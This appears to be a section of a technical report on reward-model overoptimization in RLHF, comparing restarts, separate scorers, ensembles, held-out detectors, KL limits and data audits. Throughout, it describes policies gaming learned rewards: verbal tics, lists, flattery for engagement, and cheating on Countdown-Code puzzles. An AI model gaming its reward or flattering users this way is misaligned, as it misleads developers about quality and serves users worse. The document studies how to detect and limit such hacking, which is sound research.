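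The example of detail has the same problem. The reward model trained only on answers averaging $b=4$ penalizes detail, so it would make a fresh policy starting from $b=0$ write answers that are too brief. Pooling equal numbers of old and new comparisons gives a slope of zero, which at least does no harm. This may be why pooling suits restarts, though Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies also improved when the reward model was trained on only the newest data.

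### Larger models

Meta's character models are the largest test of the whole loop. Nie and colleagues report 15 generations of these models between January 2024 and April 2025, each with 70 billion parameters. For every generation, the team used its preference models to choose the best answers to recent user messages, fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 on a mixture that included those answers, and then ran reinforcement learning with a preference model's score as the main reward. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long randomized tests.

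Version 12 was the exception, with engagement per active user falling by 2.9%. The reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, where 50% to 65% was typical, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. Retraining the reward model every generation had not stopped the policy from overoptimizing it within one generation. The team then aimed to keep the win rate on user conversations below 65%, and later versions improved again.

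Each generation started from Llama 3.1, so version 13 didn't inherit version 12's weights. The recovery fits Wolf and colleagues' finding, but the team made other changes at the same time and never tried continuing from version 12. Engagement is also an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, since people may come back for flattery.

The same study supports collecting data from the current policy. The team ran reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint with prompts taken from either recent conversations or conversations with earlier versions of the model. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user, but the experiment didn't test the effect of fresh labels.

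Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to repair a reward model for clinical counselling. A 35-billion-parameter policy had learned to exploit it through habits such as starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay". They added about 15,000 preference pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply had none of the known habits and the other had at least one. When trained against the repaired reward model, the policy again improved at first on an outside benchmark and then got worse, mostly through different habits.

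The repair barely improved the reward model's general ability to predict preferences, raising its test accuracy from 78.48% to 78.61%. It also used no new human judgments. A judge model detected the habits, and the preferred replies had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. The old model therefore helped select its replacement's training data, and any habit that it scored highly and the judge missed could appear among the preferred replies. The result is good evidence that patching known exploits isn't a complete solution, but weaker evidence against asking psychologists to compare the new policy's replies.

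### Answers that an earlier scorer chose

Wolf and colleagues did not use a reward model to filter the data for their original fine-tuned model, so restarting from it removed every effect of earlier reward models on the policy's weights. In a pipeline with rejection sampling, the fine-tuned model may already have learned from answers chosen by an earlier, worse scorer. Restarting from that model would presumably bring back the scorer's systematic errors each time, even if the current reward model no longer makes them.

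The damage should usually be milder than in Wolf and colleagues' continuing policies. Best-of-100 moves a policy by at most 3.6 nats, whereas their first-round policies collapsed at hundreds of nats, and a policy that still writes varied answers gives a better reward model something to reinforce. But a small shift can still do harm. In the Countdown-Code experiment, about 190 cheats in the fine-tuning data were enough to make a model cheat on nearly every puzzle after reinforcement learning, although the reward there still accepted the cheats. No one has tested how well a corrected reward model removes the biases of the scorer that chose the fine-tuning data.

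One precaution is to select the training answers again whenever the reward model changes. Meta's team rebuilt its rejection-sampling data for every generation, with new answers to recent messages. Rescoring stored answers takes less compute than generating new ones, but it works properly only if the developer kept the rejected answers. If only the selected answers remain, rescoring can remove bad ones but can't recover better answers that the old reward model rejected.

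Even when the prompts and answers are new, earlier turns in the conversation can contain old habits. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, so it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns, and they now clean the prompts as well as the answers.

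## Using separate scorers and other ways to limit the damage

Retraining gives each round a new reward model, but within a round that model may still both choose the fine-tuning data and supply the reward. The most direct remedy is to use a different scorer for each job. How much this helps depends on how often the two scorers make the same mistakes.

### What a second scorer can remove

In the earlier illustration, two stages of strength 2 gained nothing when one scorer did both jobs. They gained 2 points when the second scorer favoured an unrelated feature. Real pairs of scorers fall somewhere in between. Suppose the first scorer gives $q+b$ and the second gives

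$$q+\rho\,b+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,c,$$

so that their errors have correlation $\rho$. Over both stages, the average of $b$ rises by $2+2\rho$ and the average of $c$ by $2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With the same harm as before, a quarter of each squared shift, the two features together cost $2+2\rho$ points. Quality rises by 4, so the gain in true reward is $2-2\rho$.

The first stage alone gained 1 point, so the second stage helps only if the correlation $\rho$ is below 0.5. It adds half a point at 0.25 and subtracts half a point at 0.75. The threshold would be higher if the features did less harm, but the benefit of a second scorer would still depend on how independent its errors are from the first scorer's.

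Reward models trained on the same comparisons share the errors that come from that data. Splitting the comparisons between two models makes each one less accurate, and if the same people labelled both halves, both models still learn those people's tastes. Models built on the same pretrained language model also represent text in similar ways, so they are likely to score answers unlike any in their training data similarly.

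If data curation and policy optimization are equally strong, using a different scorer for each leads in theory to the same policy as using the average of the two scores in both stages. Either way, each scorer's error gets half of the total strength. Separate scorers are therefore a kind of ensemble split across stages, so experiments on ensembles, which are much more common than experiments on separate scorers, are also relevant here.

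I know of no experiment that compares using one scorer for both data curation and policy optimization with using a separate scorer for each. In the closest one, Khalifa and colleagues removed examples of cheating from their fine-tuning data but kept the flawed reward. Cheating stayed near zero, as we would hope if the filter and the reward made different errors. But they filtered the data with an exact check, which is far more accurate than a second reward model would be.

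The closest evidence for learned reward models comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model, each with a different random seed, which changed the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models of each size for each task, with almost identical accuracy on held-out comparisons. One reward model picked the best of many answers, and the others scored its picks. For the largest models, which have 3 billion parameters, the table shows how much higher the picks scored on average than an unselected answer.

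| Reward model scoring the picks | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that made them | +2.21 | +1.71 |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | +1.96 | +1.51 |
| Different pretraining seed | +1.68 | +1.38 |

About a quarter of the apparent gain on summaries, and a fifth on assistant answers, disappeared when a reward model with different pretraining scored the outputs. A reward model that differed only in its fine-tuning seed removed about half as much. Two reward models with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, so a second scorer of this kind would disagree with many of the first one's choices. Some of the remaining gain is also not real, because all 25 reward models learned from the same labels and anything they all overrate counts as quality in this test.

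A developer can also use different prompts for the two stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that reusing every prompt from the first round of fine-tuning for rejection sampling is the simplest choice but can cause some overfitting. New prompts help against errors the scorer makes only on particular prompts, but not against a general bias toward long answers.

### What ensembles fix and what they leave

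In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same data with different seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

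They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose four reward models give an answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a rival answer 1.5. The first answer wins on the average, by 2 to 1.5. The rival wins on the lowest score, by 1.5 to 1, and on the average minus 0.5 times the variance, by 1.5 to 0.

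With best-of-n and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. The gold score never declined under the two cautious rules, but it did under the plain average when labels were noisy. For PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest without visibly lowering the final gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered it.

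These results are encouraging, but the experiment's design favours ensembles. The gold model that judged the policies had also supplied the labels, and the researchers flipped labels at random. The reward models therefore shared no bias inherited from a labeller, and averaging is best at removing random mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found less benefit. They compared ensembles of five reward models whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. When each method picked the best of 64 summaries, the win rate against the supervised model was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with the pretraining ensemble, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The method of combining scores made little difference, perhaps because choosing among 64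 answers gives much less opportunity to exploit one faulty member than choosing among 12,500.

Bradley-Terry training doesn't set a reward model's zero point, so the lowest of five scores may come from the model with the lowest zero point and not from the one that rates the response lowest relative to its own zero point. To solve this, they added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

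Several habits survived every ensemble they examined under reinforcement learning:

- About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data contained lists. The share rose to roughly 50% in the policy trained with the ensemble.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

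Lists were about equally common among the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labels did not favour them overall, yet most of the reward models came to favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy has moved away from the data. If so, agreement between the models is not evidence that they are right, and a rule that penalizes disagreement will not catch the errors they share.

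Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyze an ensemble of $n$ reward models trained independently by the same recipe. Let $\bar r$ be the average score over all possible training runs of that recipe. They prove that as $n$ grows, the true reward of the policy optimized for the ensemble's average approaches that of the policy optimized for $\bar r$, with a difference that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A large ensemble is therefore nearly as good as a perfect scorer if $\bar r$ equals the true reward, but adding models doesn't remove any bias in $\bar r$.

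The effect of a reward error on the policy grows exponentially with $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the KL penalty coefficient. If every scorer in an ensemble gives lists an extra half point, the odds of a list are multiplied by 2.7 at $\beta=0.5$ and by 148 at $\beta=0.1$. A developer who uses an ensemble to remove independent errors may then weaken the penalty, which would increase the effect of the errors the scorers share.

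A single reward model can also be trained to score cautiously. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give lower scores to the answers that rejection sampling would pick. On film reviews, best-of-16 with this model beat human-written text 38.2% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary reward model. At best-of-128, the figures were 36.8% and 34.2%. The ordinary model improved as $n$ grew, so this test is stronger evidence that the pessimistic model is a better scorer than that it prevents overoptimization.

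### How often different models make the same mistake

A developer who doesn't want to train five reward models may use another company's model as the second scorer. Researchers have begun to measure whether the two models' errors are independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models that shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that judges give higher scores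 to models similar to themselves. A judge that resembles the teacher model that wrote the fine-tuning data would therefore tend to reward that teacher's habits.

Those studies measured wrong answers to questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors in judging, by asking models which of two answers was better and comparing their choices with trusted labels. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as

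$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges would. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so even an unlimited supply of such judges would be worth fewer than five.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
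|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Pairs of frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so by this measure switching from one frontier company's model to another's provides little independence. A frontier judge and an open one had a correlation of only 0.07. But accuracy also matters, because the majority vote of the three most accurate judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group.

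I suspect that the correlation of 0.56 between frontier judges' errors is partly an artefact of wrong benchmark labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same error. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge made unrelated mistakes on 3% of the pairs, each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels to test for this and saw little change, but they tested the open judges, whose own mistakes are common enough to hide the effect. The labels would need a careful recheck before 0.56 could be treated as a measurement of frontier judges' shared blind spots.

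Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a separate class of automatic judge, on grading against rubrics. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and a decision model from a second company showed a similar pattern. Some of this overlap could come from disagreement among the human raters or from unwritten grading conventions that none of the judges had access to.

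These correlations all come from fixed sets of answers, and they may change during training. Eisenstein and colleagues had their reward models rank new summaries at intervals during reinforcement learning, and the rankings agreed less as training went on, especially between models with different pretraining. A second scorer can therefore become more useful as the policy moves away from the original data. But the doubling in summary length shows that the models still share some errors.

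### A held-out scorer as a detector

A scorer that is too weak or too expensive to train against can still serve as a check. The standard example is the split-data test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against a preference model built from one half of their comparisons and checked them with one built from the other half. With the largest preference models, the two scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples.

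The test needs no new labels, but each model learns from only half the data. It also misses errors that the two models share, which can arise because both had the same pretraining and learned from the same pool of crowdworkers. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of shared errors in their runs. They measured less overoptimization with a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models than with a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

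Even an independent held-out scorer cannot show where the true reward peaks. The table applies the earlier illustration to one policy trained on $q+b$ and checked with $q+c$.

| Total strength | Rise in the training score | Rise in the held-out score | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The held-out score keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall, because it doesn't measure the harm from $b$. The widening gap shows only that the policy is acquiring something that one scorer rewards and the other doesn't, so it is a good reason to ask people to compare checkpoints. Bai and colleagues describe such comparisons as the rigorous test, and when they ran them, the ratings did not match the preference models' predictions.

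In a two-stage pipeline, the held-out scorer has to be kept out of both data selection and reinforcement learning. If it was used to select the fine-tuning data, the policy has already learned to produce what that scorer overrates, and the scores will be too high from the first step of reinforcement learning. A pipeline with a separate scorer for each stage therefore needs a third to check the policy.

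A developer can estimate the gap before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that optimizing a policy $\pi_0$ for $r$ with a KL penalty changes the average held-out score $h$ by $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(h,\,e^{r/\beta})/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which has the same form as the earlier result for a round of soft selection. The developer samples answers from $\pi_0$, scores them with both models and computes this covariance. In their experiments, the corresponding estimate of the gain in $r$ usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, but took more when the penalty was weak. These estimates are for the ideal optimum, which training may not reach, and they miss any exploit that never appears in the samples.

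### Limiting KL divergence

A cap on the total KL divergence from the original model limits every error, including those that all available scorers share, but it limits improvement in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on assistant answers with several penalty coefficients and scored the results with a larger reward model. Their small reward models have 220 million parameters and their large ones have 3 billion, and the ensembles differ in pretraining.

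| KL coefficient | One small | Five small | One large | Five large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | not run | not run | 2.25 | 2.65 |

The best penalty depends heavily on the scorer. A coefficient of 0.025 worked best for one large reward model but was disastrous for a small one. A developer who chooses 0.1 to be safe gives up about a third of what a good scorer could deliver. The ensembles got their best results at weaker penalties, so a better scorer allows a weaker penalty.

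These runs measured KL divergence from a model fine-tuned on human-preferred answers, so no earlier selection by a scorer had used up part of the KL limit.

For a given KL divergence, selecting among samples may raise the score more than optimizing the policy does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest score any method could reach at each KL divergence, for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. But they measured the score being optimized, so best-of-n's advantage may partly reflect errors in that score. At the highest KL divergences, best-of-n also needed nearly 10,000 samples per prompt to approach the limit.

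### Penalizing length

Length is the easiest bias to subtract. In the earlier length example, best-of-10 raised the average length from 150 words to 176. Subtracting half a point for each standard deviation of extra length cancels the scorer's bonus and keeps the average at 150. The gain in true reward rises slightly, from 1.03 to 1.09, because length no longer affects which response is selected.

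The size of the penalty is hard to choose because a developer can measure how the score changes with length but not how much of that change users would endorse. If half of the bonus for length reflected useful detail, cancelling the whole bonus would discard that detail too. The penalty can also have the wrong sign. The policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy earned reward by writing shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and a length penalty would have encouraged that behavior.

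If the developer adds a length penalty only during reinforcement learning, the policy has already learned from fine-tuning to write longer answers. If the two stages are equally strong, the penalty would have to be twice the scorer's bonus for length, to cancel the bonus in reinforcement learning and undo the effect of fine-tuning. It is simpler to correct the score before using it to curate data or optimize the policy. Even after a perfect length correction, the scorer may reward lists, flattery or any other feature that nobody has measured.

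### Putting the learned reward last

Chang and colleagues ordered Rufus-Air's training stages by how easily a policy could game each reward. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, with automatic checks, came directly after supervised fine-tuning. Next came instruction following, then three stages for agents that use tools, and finally open-ended answers scored by a preference judge. Instruction following also used a judge model, but they ran it early because the policy was already close to doing what it rewarded, which left little to exploit. They report no serious hacking in that stage.

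The theory of added strengths gives no reason to put this stage last, because the total is the same in any order and moving a stage to the end doesn't shorten it. Any case for putting it last must depend on effects the theory leaves out. Later stages learn from answers the policy writes, so a habit acquired early would appear throughout their training data. A final stage can also stop at the first sign of trouble without delaying other stages, and a policy that is already good should need fewer steps.

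The results are compatible with this reasoning but don't test it, since Chang and colleagues did not try the reverse order. The last stage raised the win rate on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1 to 89.1. It did little damage on three search benchmarks measured just before and after it. One score fell from 37.2 to 37.1, another fell from 54.0 to 51.4, and the third stayed at 51.1. However, a judge model picks the winners on Arena-Hard, and it may share biases with the judge that supplied the reward.

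The drawback is that no later stage can correct the final one. Chang and colleagues also point out that the order does not protect earlier gains, because every stage changes the same weights. They compared each reinforcement learning stage with the checkpoint it started from, and a developer with a flawed scorer has even more reason to do so.

### Auditing the selected answers

Before fine-tuning, a developer who has kept the rejected answers can check whether selection made any feature more common. In an example with invented numbers, a developer samples four answers to each of 2,000 prompts, selects the highest-scoring one, and counts how often several features appear in all 8,000 answers and in the 2,000 selected ones. For each feature, the developer also takes 300 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the feature and one without, and records which answer the scorer rates higher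 and which one human readers prefer.

| Feature | Share of all answers | Share of winners | Scorer prefers the answer with it | People prefer the answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list | 8% | 14% | 70% | 51% |
| Cites a source | 10% | 15% | 64% | 65% |
| Admits uncertainty | 12% | 9% | 42% | 55% |

If lists did not affect the score, about 160 of the winners would contain one, and chance would rarely push the number above 185. The actual number is 280, so selection clearly favours lists. The human comparisons show that this is a mistake, because people have no preference for lists. The scorer also favours cited sources, but people like them about as much, so the developer can leave those answers alone. People also like admissions of uncertainty, which the scorer is removing. A developer who looked only for features that had become more common would miss that loss.

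To restore the original share of lists, the developer replaces the winner on 120 of the 280 prompts with the best answer that has no list. Those prompts get a somewhat lower-scoring answer, and the other 1,880 don't change.

The audit also allows a rough forecast for the next stage. Selection multiplied the odds of a list by about 1.9. If reinforcement learning with the same scorer is three times as strong, the theory of added strengths predicts lists in about 52% of answers with the original data and 36% with the repaired data. Cleaning the data removes only the first stage's contribution, so the developer should also use the finding to correct the reward.

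This kind of audit would have missed the cheats in Countdown-Code, because filtering barely changed their share. A developer therefore also needs to read some of the selected answers and look for anything that would be harmful if it spread, even if it is rare.

The method also finds only features that someone thought to count. *IR³* (2026) proposes a more automatic approach, which uses a trained model's behaviour to infer the reward it seems to be optimizing, then splits that reward into a legitimate part and a part tied to hacking. One of its four repair methods fine-tunes the model on answers that score well on the legitimate part and don't exceed a threshold on the hacking part. This could find habits nobody had listed, but the filter is then another learned scorer, and the fine-tuned model can pick up its errors.
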